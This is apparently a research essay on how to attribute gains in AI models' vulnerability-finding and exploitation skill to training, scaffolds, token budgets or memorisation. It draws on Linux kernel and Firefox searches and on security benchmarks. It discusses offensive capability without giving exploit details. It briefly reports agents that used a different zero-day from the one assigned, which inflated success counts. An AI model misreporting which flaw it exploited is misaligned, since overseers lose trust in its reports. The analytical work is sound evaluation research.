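| Heelan's Linux flaw, finds in 100 runs | o3 with less code to read: 1 to 8 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3: 3 to 8 |
| AISI's security challenges, time horizon | Best models with 20 times the tokens: 2 to 14 hours | The same gain would take about 13 months of new models |
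| ExploitBench, memory access inside the sandbox | GPT-5.5 with reminders: 13 to 22 flaws | GPT-5.5 to Mythos Preview: 13 to 35 |
| ExploitBench, full control | GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's scaffold: 0 to 1 flaw | GPT-5.5 to Mythos Preview: 0 to 18 |

Changing how a model is used can help it find and reproduce flaws about as much as switching to a new model. Such changes did very little for complete exploits, at least with the budgets Lee and Brumley allowed. The gains in the first column are probably somewhat overstated, since researchers are more likely to publish a change that helped.

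The information available to models can also affect the gap between them. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when the testers added access to the source code, according to The Decoder. The newer model apparently made better use of the extra information.

### Why training and computation are hard to separate

It would be convenient to add the two columns together and say that a third of the progress, for example, came from computation and the rest from training. This doesn't work if the newer model benefits more from a larger budget. Suppose an older and a newer model had these success rates:

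| | Small budget | Large budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 10% | 22% |
| Newer model | 12% | 48% |

Going from the older model with a small budget to the newer one with a large budget adds 38 points. The larger budget alone adds 12 points, and the newer model alone adds 2. The other 24 points need both changes, so neither the 2 points the model adds before the budget increase nor the 26 it adds afterward is its true share.

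AISI's results look somewhat like this invented example. Models from before November 2025 gained less from large budgets than those released that month. For models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The size of the effect depends on whether one measures it in hours or as a ratio. The larger budget raised one recent model's time horizon sixfold, from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and that of the best models sevenfold, from 2 to 14 hours. The gap between them grew from about 80 minutes to 10 hours, but the ratio only rose from about 3 to 3.5.

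Reinforcement learning on long tasks is probably one reason newer models make better use of large token budgets. It can strengthen behaviors such as dropping a bad hypothesis early, which matter far more in an attempt of several million tokens than in one of a few thousand.

Developers also train models to work with particular tools. OpenAI says it optimised GPT-5.2-Codex for long tasks through compaction, which condenses long sessions. AISI gave all the models in its study a compaction tool, but a model trained to use one should benefit more. GPT-5.5 may have done so well in Codex CLI partly because OpenAI trained it there. Lee and Brumley warn, however, that a model given reminders throughout its training could learn to rely on them.

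An equal budget is therefore not a neutral test, and it is also hard to define. Opus 4.7 splits text into tokens differently from Opus 4.6, so the same text can take up to 35% more tokens. With the same token limit, Opus 4.7 could read as little as three-quarters as much code. A limit on turns avoids this problem, but Opus 4.7 also reasons more in the later turns of a long task. Under ExploitGym's time limit, some models completed about eight times as many turns as others. With a spending limit, how much a model can do depends on what its developer charges.

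Computation in training and computation in use can partly replace each other, but the rate of exchange varies. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model with a tenth of the training computation needs roughly 25 times as much computation in use to reach the same score. That figure comes from general AI tests, not security tests. The paper also finds that larger models gain more per token on long, hard tasks, so a smaller model is probably at a greater disadvantage on a difficult exploit than on a simple missing check.

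Computation used to run one model can also produce training data for the next. If a model finds a certain kind of flaw once in a hundred runs, its developer can run it a hundred times, keep the successful run and train a new model on it. The new model might then find such flaws in one run out of ten, and someone comparing the two releases would attribute the whole gain to better training.

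## Vulnerabilities found in real software

A model cannot have memorised a flaw in current software that nobody had found before. But researchers can only count such finds, not calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many flaws there are. The count also depends on how much time and money the researchers spent, and each search leaves fewer flaws for the next, usually removing the easy ones first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, an older model finds 30, and the maintainers fix them. A newer model that would have found 50 of the original 100, including those 30, can now find only 20, so its count is lower even though it is the better model.

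### OpenAI's three searches of the Linux kernel

In 2026, OpenAI searched the Linux kernel with three different models, which is the closest thing to a series of searches of the same software. The main results are local privilege escalation exploits, which let an attacker who can already run programs from an ordinary account on a machine gain the powers of its administrator, called root on Linux.

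OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced 24 Linux root exploits by June. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 at a cost of $513,690, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits de privilegios en Linux*. In October, a model OpenAI hadn't yet named produced exploits for 948 distinct flaws at a cost of $1,213,430, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* identifies that model as GPT-6 Cyber, the version of GPT-6 Astra with extra security training.

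| Search | Model | Privilege escalation results | Cost | Cost per flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported in June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 24 | – | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | about $3,090 |
| October | GPT-6 Cyber | 948 | $1,213,430 | about $1,280 |

The June figure isn't comparable with the other two. OpenAI says that the June search turned up hundreds of issues and that it counted only those its system had automatically produced a proof of concept for. Some of the jump to 166 could therefore come from testing more of the candidates rather than finding more flaws.

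Between July and October, the count rose 5.7-fold, while spending and the number of flaws found per dollar each rose 2.4-fold. At July's cost per flaw, October's budget would have paid for about 390 flaws, so the larger budget accounts for roughly 225 of the 782 additional ones. That is probably an overestimate, because extra spending usually yields less as the easy flaws run out.

The better value for money isn't all due to the model, though. The costs are in API credits, which OpenAI prices itself, so a price difference between the two models would change the cost per flaw even if they used the same amount of computation. The comparison also combines a new generation of models with additional security training, because GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model and GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised one.

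OpenAI also worked on its pipeline, the series of agents and checks that each candidate vulnerability passes through. Better tooling comes partly from better models. Engineers at Trail of Bits, a security company working with OpenAI, used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build, in less than a day, a fuzzing set-up covering dozens of entry points. They estimate that building it by hand would have taken at least several weeks.

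Finally, the kernel changed between July and October. Maintainers had three more months to fix flaws, which should have made the October search harder, but developers also added new code, which brings new flaws. In Chrome's V8 engine, for example, three of five exploitable flaws that OpenAI reported by June were only days old when its researchers found them. The October total may also include kernel flaws found in July that were still unfixed.

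### From 2,308 candidates to 948 flaws

In the October search, one group of agents first picked out the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and that matter for security. This left about 7% of the code, or 2.8 million lines. A second group read that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents then spent 30 hours trying to trigger these flaws in isolated virtual machines, and succeeded with 1,724.

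Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* calls the other 584 candidates false positives, but some of them may be real. Some kernel flaws appear only on particular hardware or when two operations happen in a particular order, and an agent can easily fail to reproduce them. Even if all 584 were false, three-quarters of the candidates were real. With o3 in 2025, Heelan got about one useful report for every 50 useless ones, although his model had no tools and OpenAI's agents worked in a much more elaborate system.

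According to Punto Informatico, the agents judged that 1,238 of the reproduced flaws allowed privilege escalation and 313 leaked information. They wrote working root exploits for 1,169 of the 1,238, about 94%, on a standard desktop system with its usual protections on. GPT-6 Cyber scores only 48.5% on ExploitGym, but ExploitGym contains many flaws that probably nobody could exploit. In the October search, the agents had already set aside the flaws that looked useless to an attacker.

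OpenAI then used the proposed patches to group exploits that relied on the same flaw, which reduced the 1,169 exploits to 948 flaws. This total depends on how the fixes are split into patches. For example, if a programmer had copied code that lacked a length check into five drivers, the mistake would count as five flaws if each driver had its own patch, but only one if a single patch fixed them all.

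Root access is a fairly reliable sign of success, but it doesn't show which flaw the agent used. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful root exploits. Human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different zero-day from the one assigned, as agents sometimes did in ExploitGym. All 20 still gave root access, so a maintainer would want to know about them, but they distort the count. If an agent gets in through a flaw already on the list, the assigned candidate looks exploitable too. OpenAI tightened the rules and added an independent check that each exploit used the assigned flaw. If the July search came before that change, its total of 166 may be slightly too high, and the improvement since then slightly larger than it looks.

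People outside OpenAI have so far confirmed only a small part of the 948 flaws. Ten days after the search began, kernel maintainers had fixed 61 and had patches waiting for another 43, together 11% of the total. People were discussing a further 299 in public. The rest rely on OpenAI's own checks, although its security researchers review every exploit before the company reports it.

OpenAI also says that a sample of 166 exploits used ten techniques that its researchers and the outside experts they consulted had never seen. July's total was also 166, so the sample may consist of July's exploits. If so, the techniques came from GPT-5.6 Sol and aren't evidence of what GPT-6 Cyber added. OpenAI has kept the details secret for safety reasons, so other experts can't yet judge how new the techniques are.

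To test the pipeline on a harder target than an ordinary desktop system, OpenAI also ran it on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google bounty programme with a hardened kernel that gives attackers less to work with. In 112 hours it produced 21 privilege escalation exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each, less than 25% more than in the main search. By comparison, the programme had accepted 26 confirmed zero-day exploits of this kind from all its participants in 2026. Google hasn't accepted OpenAI's 21, so the two counts are comparable only if those exploits are valid.

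### Firefox after earlier models had searched it

Anthropic reported 112 real bugs to Mozilla from its search with Opus 4.6, and 14 of them were high-severity vulnerabilities. Ben Asher and colleagues point out that this is equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

In November, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity. Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, said the model found flaws even after Mozilla had used several generations of frontier models to harden the browser.

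GPT-6 Cyber's total is nearly six times as high as Opus 4.6's, even though earlier searches had presumably removed many of the easier flaws. This result is about finding flaws, unlike Anthropic's Firefox exploit test. A comparison of effort would make it even stronger, since Opus 4.6 found its flaws in two weeks and would surely have found more in a longer search. Firefox had also gained new code by November, so some of the 81 flaws may not have existed when the earlier models searched it.

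In April, after using Mythos Preview on its browser, Mozilla said it had not seen any bugs that "couldn’t have been found by an elite human researcher", GamingOnLinux (2026) reports. Models may therefore be finding more vulnerabilities because they can examine far more code than the few people with that level of skill, rather than because they notice kinds of mistake that people can't understand. They still have to reason well enough to recognise a mistake when they reach it.

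### Why two equally good models find different flaws

Different models can find different flaws in the same code, so finding flaws that earlier models missed doesn't by itself prove that a newer model is better. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a study in which Echo, a security company, gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 (an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai) the same three open-source projects and the same scaffold. The models produced 446 findings. After removing duplicates, false positives and issues that an attacker couldn't reach, Echo had 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

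A simple calculation shows how little overlap one should expect. Suppose the projects contain N issues and each model has the same chance p of finding any one of them, independently of the other models. The expected numbers are then

found by exactly one model: 3Np(1 − p)²

found by exactly two: 3Np²(1 − p)

found by all three: Np³

Dividing the second line by the first gives p / (1 − p) = 20/100, so p is 1/6. Putting this into the first line gives N = 288. The expected number of issues found by all three models is then 288/216, or about 1.3, and the actual number was 1.

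These crude assumptions fit the data surprisingly well. They imply that each model found about 48 issues and that all three missed another 167. The estimate of 167 is very uncertain. It would be too low because some real flaws are harder to find than others, and any false alarms left among the 121 would make it too high, because two models rarely report the same false alarm.

If two such models, equally good by assumption, searched the code one after the other, the second would find about 48 issues, including 40 that the first had missed. Finding flaws that earlier models missed is therefore weak evidence of progress. The 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox are more impressive because there are so many of them.

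Two runs of the same model might overlap just as little. In Heelan's experiment, o3 found the target vulnerability in only 8 of 100 runs, so two independent runs would both find it less than 1% of the time. Echo's totals don't show whether the three models have different strengths or whether each happened to find different vulnerabilities out of many. Running one model three times and counting the overlap would help settle this.

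Mythos 5.1 produced the most validated findings overall, but no model led on all three projects. The Mythos search cost $303, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. Ten runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would cost about as much as one Mythos search, and might find more if they didn't repeat each other too much. If one model finds a third of the flaws and another finds a sixth, the first is better at finding vulnerabilities, however small the overlap. Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, therefore goes too far in calling the question of which model is best the wrong one.

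Echo's conclusion also suits its business as a security vendor. Its technology chief, Eylam Milner, argues that after finding flaws, companies still have to validate them, patch them and deliver the fixes. The result could well be right, but outsiders can't check it yet because Echo hasn't named the projects, whose maintainers are still dealing with the reports. Many of the issues were also minor. The models rated 45% of the issues high or critical, and only 26% kept such a rating after validation.

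Searches seem to overlap much more when they target the same kind of flaw. During a safety evaluation, GPT-5.5 found a Firefox flaw that Mozilla patched two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. OpenAI says the patch led five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw. Those five presumably all relied on that flaw. A heavily defended browser may have only a few flaws good enough to win a contest, whereas Echo counted even minor ones. If so, searches can overlap little across all flaws and still overlap heavily on the most dangerous ones.

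### What maintainers saw

People who maintain popular software see reports from many researchers using many different models. They don't sell models, so their observations are a useful check on AI companies' claims.

In 2025, cURL received 185 security reports, about twice as many as the year before, and fewer than 5% described a real security problem. Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer, was convinced that AI had produced many of the bogus reports, and he eventually stopped paying rewards for reports. In early 2026, the project received even more reports, but almost all the bogus ones had disappeared. KIOS reports that in the first three months of the year, his team found and fixed more vulnerabilities than in either of the two previous years.

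The share of reports that described a vulnerability rose only from under 5% to about 10%. The other reports changed more, from mostly worthless in 2025 to mostly describing real bugs.

Stenberg noticed the change after the release of several new models in late 2025. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the software security company Corridor, dates it to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Linux maintainers describe a similar change. A summary on daily.dev says that reports to the kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that Opus 4.6 found significantly more bugs than models only months older.

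The timing fits AISI's finding that models released in November 2025 began to benefit more from large token budgets. But Stenberg also stopped paying rewards, which removed the reason to send in worthless reports for money. This could explain why the bad reports disappeared, but not why his team suddenly had so many more real vulnerabilities to fix. People who report vulnerabilities usually don't say whether they used AI, let alone which model, so nobody can match the reports to particular releases.

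Maintainers also see only the reports people choose to send. By mid-2026, Trail of Bits was reviewing every finding by hand before passing it on, and OpenAI acknowledged that frontier models still produced many false positives. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that GitHub began requiring a working demonstration with each report to its bounty programme, and that Linux creator Linus Torvalds asked people to verify AI-generated reports and help with the repairs. Such filtering can raise the quality of reports even if the model doesn't improve.

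Torvalds also treats any bug found with AI as already public, presumably because other people can find it with the same tools. This is a sensible precaution even if separate searches find mostly different bugs, because a maintainer can't know which ones an attacker has also found. In November he wrote that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which he thought sounded "lovely if true".

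### Why disclosure counts are a poor measure

Public vulnerability records cover far more software than any single campaign. Most new entries get a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared international catalogue. Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 new CVEs in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

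A doubling in seven months is hard to explain without AI, but it doesn't mean that models became twice as good. The count could have risen just as much if twice as many people had started searching with the same model. Software companies also publish flaws in batches, so comparing two single months can exaggerate or hide a trend. New software adds flaws too, but AI-related programs, such as tools for building agents, explain little of the rise. They accounted for more than 1,500 of the roughly 60,000 disclosures in the first eight months of 2026, or about 2.5%.

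The records can't show how many of these flaws a model found, because there is no standard way to mark flaws found by AI. Google's researchers think the public data considerably undercount AI's contribution. Cloud companies often fix such flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE number, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

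Half of the flaws that Google's researchers thought AI had probably found would let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the other flaws. They think this is largely because research teams tend to use AI to examine important infrastructure, where a mistake is more likely to be serious.

Attackers' use of zero-days has risen much more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggested to ITPro that models might be good at known flaws but not yet able to find significant new ones on a large scale. OpenAI's Linux and Firefox results, published a few weeks later, are strong evidence against this. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, so the number of zero-days used in attacks is a poor guide to how many a model could find.

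## Comparisons that could separate training from other causes

If security training explains most of the progress, security scores should have risen faster than scores on coding and reasoning tests. Anthropic published general test scores for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which allows a rough check. The table lists some of those scores alongside the two models' scores on CyberGym, which tests reproducing known flaws, and ExploitGym, which tests exploiting flaws.

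| Test | Subject | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 91.3% | 94.5% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| OSWorld | Using desktop programs | 72.7% | 79.6% | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| CyberGym (revised score) | Reproducing flaws | 73.8% | 83.1% | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Code repair | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| ExploitGym | Exploitation | 1.7% | 17.5% | 15.8 | 12 |
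| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 65.4% | 82.0% | 16.6 | 2.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder code changes | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 3.1 |
| USAMO 2026 | Olympiad maths proofs | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55.3 | 55 |

The gains in points are not comparable with each other, because a point is harder to gain in some places than in others. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* predicts a model's score on a test with an S-shaped curve:

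score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. If α is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of ability raises its score to 73%. For a model that starts three units higher, the same improvement raises the score only from 95% to 98%. If α is 0.5, one more unit of ability raises the first model's score from 50% to 62%.

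The last column of the table uses odds, the number of successes per failure. Rearranging the formula gives

score / (1 − score) = e^(α(C − D))

so a given gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever the model started. This removes the effect of the starting point but not of α, which differs between tests.

The odds of success rose less on CyberGym than on any of the three coding tests. If Opus 4.6's original score of 66.6% is used, they rose 2.5-fold, still at the low end of the coding results. The comparison is rough because Anthropic ran CyberGym with extended thinking off and the general tests at maximum effort. But it provides no evidence that skill at reproducing known flaws improved faster than coding.

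The odds on ExploitGym rose much more, as expected if Mythos Preview had practised exploitation. However, they rose even more on the maths olympiad, which security training is unlikely to explain. General improvement can apparently produce a very large jump on tasks where many steps all have to be right. The olympiad has only six problems, and two of the three judges were Anthropic's own models, but it took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the solutions.

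Anthropic's index of general capability also rose 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, depending on where the company divided the trend. Anthropic attributes the faster rise to specific advances by its human researchers, which it won't describe publicly. The same advances may have improved the model's security skills.

### Time horizons for security and software

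Time horizons avoid some of the trouble with percentage points because they measure performance in different fields in the same unit, human working time. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI also fitted a curve to data from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software tasks, and found a doubling time of 4.2 months. Doubling times of 4.7 and 4.2 months mean that horizons grow 5.9-fold a year for security and 7.2-fold for software.

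The difference is too small to mean much. Leaving out any one model moves AISI's security estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a series by the firm Lyptus Research in which the security horizon doubled every 5.7 months from 2024. That series uses a 50% success rate, so it is only loosely comparable. None of these estimates suggests that security skill grew faster than software skill up to early 2026.

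Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortened the doubling time for software only slightly, from 4.2 to 4 months. Security ability may therefore have improved faster than software ability that spring, but one extra model rarely changes a fitted trend much. AISI's tasks also can't measure how far above the trend the newest models are, because only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

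In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, disagrees that there was a jump and describes the models' security skills as following a longstanding trend. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's results, or with those of Epoch AI, which placed GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about seven.

Even similar doubling times would not identify the cause, because both horizons depend on how long a model can work without losing track of the task. Training on long tasks of any kind could therefore raise both.

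### Why correlation can't identify the cause

Language models that do better on one test tend to do better on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* measures this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation is 0.79 for two tests in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for two tests in different categories.

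Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* computes the weighted sums of test scores that capture the most variation between models. A single sum captures about half of it and gives similar positive weights to tests of science, maths and programming. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews similar studies. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor that accounts for 65.6% of the variance, while an earlier analysis of 29 models found several correlated abilities instead of one.

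These studies provide little direct evidence about security. Epoch AI's general index contains almost no security tests. Its security index adds 34, but the method scales that index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The security index can therefore show a sudden jump, but not whether models' security skills have improved faster than their general ability over several years.

If a developer doubles both its programming and its security training tasks with every release, security and coding scores will rise together even if practice at one doesn't improve the other. They will also rise together if the developer adds only programming tasks and that practice improves security skills too. Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "contingent" and "deep" worlds, respectively, and points out that test scores look much the same in both. The correlations are even less informative when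 they include models released years apart, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test.

Exceptions to the general pattern are more useful. In Epoch AI's data, the strongest pattern after the general factor is that Claude models score better than others at operating software and worse at vision and advanced maths. This matches Anthropic's apparent priorities, which is some evidence that developers improve skills separately, although the pattern is barely stronger than noise. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are another exception, since their general scores are nearly equal but their skill at exploitation differs. Explaining these exceptions requires an experiment that changes one possible cause and holds the others fixed.

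### Old and new models in old and new scaffolds

To separate the model from its tooling, testers can run an old and a new model in both an old and a new scaffold, with the same tasks and limits. Suppose the success rates are as follows:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 45% | 65% |

Comparing only the two releases as sold, each with the scaffold of its time, shows a gain of 45 points (20 to 65). Changing the model first adds 25 points (20 to 45), and the scaffold then adds 20. Changing the scaffold first adds 10 points (20 to 30), and the model then adds 35. The model's share therefore depends on the order, and averaging the two orders gives 30 points for the model and 15 for the scaffold.

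The average is a fair way to divide the credit, but as with larger budgets, some of the gain needs both changes. The model alone adds 25 points and the scaffold alone adds 10, which leaves another 10:

65 − 45 − 30 + 20 = 10

The new scaffold helps the new model more than the old one, and this interaction is real. The scaffold multiplies the new model's odds of success by 2.3 and the old model's by only 1.7, so the interaction isn't just a result of measuring in percentage points. It could arise because the developer trained the new model in the new scaffold, or because a better model makes better use of a debugger.

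Detecting an interaction takes a lot of data because the errors in all four scores add up. The 95% margin of error on the 10-point interaction would be about 18 points with 100 tasks and one attempt at each, and about 5 points with CyberGym's 1,507 tasks.

Testers could run an old and a new model in both an old and a new scaffold. If the old model nearly caught up in the new scaffold, better tooling would explain most of the progress. If the new model kept its lead in both scaffolds, the cause would more likely be training. A lead that appeared only in the new scaffold would suggest that the developer had trained the model to use those tools. The testers should spend the same effort adjusting the instructions for each combination, because instructions written for the new model could put the old one at a disadvantage. Anyone with paid access could run this test, as long as the developer still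 offers the old model.

Anthropic has published a similar comparison for tests outside security, with and without tools:

| Test | Opus 4.6, without and with tools | Mythos Preview, without and with tools | Points added by tools: old, new | Odds multiplied by: old, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 40.0%, 53.1% | 56.8%, 64.7% | 13.1, 7.9 | 1.7, 1.4 |
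| FigQA (scientific figures) | 58.5%, 75.1% | 79.7%, 89.0% | 16.6, 9.3 | 2.1, 2.1 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (locating items on screen) | 57.7%, 83.1% | 79.5%, 92.8% | 25.4, 13.3 | 3.6, 3.3 |
| CharXiv (reading charts) | 61.5%, 78.9% | 86.1%, 93.2% | 17.4, 7.1 | 2.3, 2.2 |

Tools raised the older model's score by more points than the newer model's on every test, the opposite of the invented example. The difference almost disappears on the last three tests when measured in odds, because the newer model had less room to improve there. Anyone claiming that a newer model depends less on its tools should therefore show it on both scales.

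*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) applies the idea to security more widely. It tests ten models on eight security benchmarks to measure how choices in the testing process change scores and model comparisons. Those benchmarks mostly test security knowledge and threat analysis, so the same study still needs to be done for finding vulnerabilities.

### Equal budgets at several levels

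Giving an older and a newer model the same budget shows whether the newer one is better or merely used more computation. Testing several budgets also shows what kind of advantage it has. If the older model reaches the same score with five times as many tokens, the newer model is more efficient. If the older model stops improving at a lower score, it probably lacks a skill that more tokens can't replace.

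On BrowseComp, which tests searches for obscure facts online, Mythos Preview scored 86.9%. Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% but used 4.9 times as many tokens. Looser time limits can widen the gap between models. When Anthropic reran Terminal-Bench with the latest fixes from the test's maintainers and about four times as much time, Mythos Preview gained 10 points and GPT-5.4 gained 7. The two models ran in different scaffolds, so the rerun doesn't isolate the effect of the extra time.

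The closest security comparison to this is AISI's plot of how many steps of a simulated network attack each model completes as it uses more tokens, up to 100 million. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had ten runs at that limit. Some older models had only five, so their averages are less certain.

A budget limit can determine which models appear to work. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With a 20-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have failed in at least half of its runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least half.

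The models also have to be tested on the same tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* concludes from the Zero Energy results that these models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, but the Mythos Preview result it cites comes from an easier network. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy.

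Comparisons of models with equal budgets are especially lacking for searches of real software. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The increase coincided with Mythos Preview's release, but also with Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in credits to use it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in cURL, which other AI tools had already searched, and raised four false alarms.

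A fairer test would give both models the same budget to search the same frozen copy of a program. The copy should contain code written after both models' training cutoffs, because otherwise the newer model's training data may include descriptions of the fixes.

### Checkpoints from a single training run

Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training. These share the same size and architecture, so testing them with the same scaffold and budget shows when the model's security skill improved. A large rise during reinforcement learning on ordinary programming would suggest that general training in code caused the improvement, while a rise that began only with the security tasks would point to security training.

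Checkpoints of the same model can differ greatly in security skill. Epoch AI reports that an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5 at security, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview than the one in its first report. The newer checkpoint completed the 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, and solved an industrial network that the earlier one had not. The industrial network result is stronger evidence of improvement, because if both checkpoints were equally good at the 32-step attack, chance would produce a gap that large more than one time in three. Neither Epoch AI nor AISI says what training took place between the checkpoints.

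A model that has only been pre-trained is hard to test fairly because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions or use tools. It might fail every task even if it could recognize most missing length checks. Testers could give each checkpoint the same brief training in using the scaffold, then allow it hundreds of attempts per task. If the early checkpoint eventually solved the same tasks as the final one, later training would mainly have made the model more reliable.

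The order of training stages also affects the result, as it does with scaffolds, because a simple before-and-after comparison attributes any joint effect entirely to the last stage.

### Paired runs with and without security data

The most direct experiment trains two copies of the same checkpoint. One trains on security tasks, and the other gets an equal amount of training on ordinary programming tasks, with attempts of similar length. The difference in how much they improve at finding vulnerabilities would show what the security content added. Repeating the experiment from an earlier, weaker checkpoint would show whether security training works better on a model that already codes well.

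The developer would also have to decide what counts as a security task. It could train one model without the tasks labelled as security, and another that also leaves out every programming task whose repair fixes a vulnerability. A large difference between the two would mean that models learn much of their security skill from bug fixes that aren't labelled as security. Testing three or four amounts of security data would give stronger evidence, because a steady rise in skill is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference.

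Anthropic tried to make Opus 4.7 weaker at security, and OpenAI specialised GPT-6 Cyber from GPT-6 Astra. Both are partial versions of this experiment, but neither company has published scores for a copy that got the same amount of other training. Researchers have trained small open models in pairs, though usually without a copy that practises ordinary tasks instead of security tasks.

Both copies should also take coding tests to see whether security practice helps or harms other skills. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) does this for a small security model, with ten general tests alongside the security ones. It compares the model with Meta's general version of Llama 3.1, which has the same base but also differs in its general post-training.

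Outsiders could run the experiment on stronger open models than before. In 2025, the best open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed ones on security tasks, and AISI has since measured a smaller gap. But reinforcement learning on such large models is still expensive, and their developers rarely publish the checkpoint from just before security training.

### Tracing a skill to training examples

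Researchers can also start from something the model does and look for the training examples behind it. One method, the influence function, estimates how the probability of an answer would change if a particular example had counted slightly more in training:

influence ≈ ∇log P(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log P(example)

Each ∇ term is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that text more likely. H measures how quickly the fit to the rest of the training data worsens as the parameters move in each direction. An example gets a high score if learning it also makes the answer more likely.

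For the chat server, the answer might be the model's statement that the code never compares the nickname's length with 32. If the training examples that most influenced this statement were write-ups of old vulnerabilities, the skill would probably come from security text. If they were ordinary debugging sessions, general training would be the more likely source. The developer could check the estimate by retraining a small model without the highest-scoring examples.

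Searching the training data for matching text is easier, but finding a test's answers there doesn't mean that they raised the score. Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, the chart test, in its pre-training data, yet Mythos Preview scored higher on 100 altered versions of the questions than on the originals.

Influence functions work better for pre-training and fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves. A skill may also depend slightly on each of millions of examples instead of heavily on a few. The method requires both the model's parameters and its training data, which only the developer has for the leading models.

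### Flaws that no model could have memorised

Testing models on flaws disclosed after all their training data ended can also show how much contamination matters. Suppose the new model leads the old one by 20 points on older flaws and by 12 on the fresh ones. If the two sets are equally hard, the 8-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how much memorisation added to the new model's lead. This test needs no special access, but the set of fresh flaws goes out of date with each new release.

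Altered flaws stay useful as tests for longer. Testers could move the chat server's missing check into another function and change the size of the memory slot, so that the old proof of concept no longer works. A model that understood the flaw should do about as well on the new version, but one that had memorised the original would do worse.

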